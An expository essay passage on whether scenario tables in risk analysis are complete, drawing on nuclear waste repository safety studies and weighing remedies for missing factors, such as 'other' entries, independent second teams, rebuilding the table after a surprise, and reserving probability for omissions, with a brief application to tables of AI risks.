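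They offer less help with missing factors. Experts may search only among the factors they know best, misjudge what matters, or drop an idea to agree with the group. Some factors may be beyond anything the experts could think of. The review discusses these causes but otherwise concentrates on generating scenarios, where progress is expected to be easier. That focus is sensible, but it means that filling the largest gap depends on the experience of whoever draws up the list.

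### A bound on the remaining uncertainty

*Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2019) gives analysts a way to calculate whether an analysis is comprehensive. The analyst finds the lowest and highest probabilities, consistent with the evidence, that the dose will exceed the threshold. The analysis is comprehensive if the regulator's limit on this probability lies outside that range, because the repository then clearly passes or fails. A set of scenarios can therefore be sufficient for one limit and insufficient for a stricter one. Salo and colleagues later used the same test in their three-way rule for cross-impact judgements.

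In *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019) report two risk intervals for the Belgian repository, 0.03% to 99% and 3.3% to 86%, depending on how they chose the simulations. They stress that this was not an actual safety assessment. Both intervals are far too wide to settle whether the risk is below, say, 10%. They are still useful because engineers can see from them that more work is needed, whereas a handful of representative scenarios might have made the analysis look finished.

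The interval covers only combinations of the listed values. The Belgian table has one earthquake factor, with one value for each of two strengths, so a second earthquake can't affect the result. Let u be the probability that something outside the table decides the outcome. If we know nothing about how harmful that would be, the real probability of harm, P, satisfies

(1 − u) × L ≤ P ≤ (1 − u) × U + u.

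Suppose the limit is 1% and the calculated upper bound is 0.5%. The repository passes, but that verdict is justified only if u is below about 0.5%. More simulations can bring L and U closer together, but they provide no information about u.

### Four remedies and what they cost

The simplest addition to a table is an "other" value in every factor, which allows for a missing value but not a missing factor. In a table of ten factors with five values each, this raises the number of configurations from 9.8 million to 60.5 million, and 84% of these contain at least one "other". It also adds 495 pairs to judge, and a group can hardly reject any of them, since nobody knows what "other" stands for. A narrower entry works better because it prompts a specific question. For example, the nuclear catalogue includes "Undetected features", which can lead a geologist to ask how large a crack the survey could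 have missed. An equivalent for AI would be "dangerous ability that the tests didn't detect". There is little evidence, though, that entries like these lead people to new scenarios.

A second team could build its own table without seeing the first. This would take six or seven experts at least another day, and the overlap between the tables gives a rough estimate of how many factors both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 12 factors and the other lists 10, with 8 in common. The second team found two thirds of the first team's factors, so its 10 may be about two thirds of all the factors, which would make 15. Together the teams named 14, which leaves one missing. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious factors and overlook the same obscure ones.

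Some indirect evidence supports using separate teams. Tosoni and colleagues note that many workshop methods favour consensus over diversity, and in the experiments Lewis reviewed, people working alone produced more distinct ideas in total. VTT, a Finnish research centre, concludes that brainstorming or workshops may be essential to the exploratory side of repository scenarios, even where the rest of the method is mathematical. For the latest version of its *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List* (2024), NEA checked the entries against a Swedish catalogue, and it calls the resulting update minor. This is mildly reassuring, but national programmes often start from the international list, so agreement between catalogues may partly reflect a common origin.

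Tosoni and colleagues also suggest recording the share of experts who named each factor and using it as a probability when describing how uncertain the list is. The record would be useful, but a low share shouldn't count against a factor, because a factor that only one expert thought of may be that expert's most useful contribution.

Rebuilding the table after a surprise has the best record of the four, since the nuclear list gained entries when users compared it with newer studies. Swift's rule is to add any relevant scenario that the analysis doesn't cover, unless somebody can show that it is insignificant. A near miss or a critic's suggestion is enough to prompt an addition, even without an accident. When the group adds a factor, it has to judge more pairs and reconsider some old judgements, which people may have made with one value of the missing factor in mind. The group also has to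 work quickly. Nine years passed between NEA's survey and the publication of the new list, a delay that may be acceptable for a repository but would make a table of AI risks useless. Rebuilding also comes too late to help if the surprise is an irreversible catastrophe.

The analyst can also reserve some probability, u, for whatever the table leaves out, but its value is hard to defend. She could check how many past incidents fit none of her configurations. If 3 out of 40 fit none, 7.5% is a reasonable starting point for incidents of that kind, though it is little help in estimating rare disasters. Where a regulator's limit is one in a million, nobody could justify a u small enough to leave the verdict unchanged. Tosoni and colleagues cite similar advice against dividing all the probability among competing computer models, because the correct model may not be among them. Like Kaplan and Garrick's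 "other" category, a reserve accounts for omitted scenarios in the estimate but doesn't identify any particular danger.

### Does a table reveal gaps or hide them?

Supporters of catalogues argue that a written table at least lets other people see what is missing. Swift expects every potentially relevant factor to have an entry that the analysts have evaluated, with a documented reason for including or excluding it. A reader with a new worry can then look it up, whereas four stories about the future wouldn't show whether the writers had rejected that worry or never thought of it.

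Critics of full tables can object to calling them exhaustive. Swift, who worked at the same American laboratory as Kuhlman, writes that nobody can formally prove that a set of future events is complete. Tosoni and colleagues agree, since analysts can work only with factors they can conceive of. Yet Kuhlman and colleagues call the initial lists "exhaustive" and give completeness as a primary reason for using the international database. A minister who reads "exhaustive" in a summary is unlikely to learn about this limitation.

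Which side is right depends on the kind of gap. A reader can notice an empty cell, or wonder what lies between "all" and "none", because the neighbouring entries draw attention to it, but nothing in the table shows that a factor is missing. The best protection is to list below the published table the factors that the group considered and dropped, and any cases that it couldn't place. The Centre for Future Generations did this for a Chinese move against Taiwan, which it dropped from its table of AI futures.
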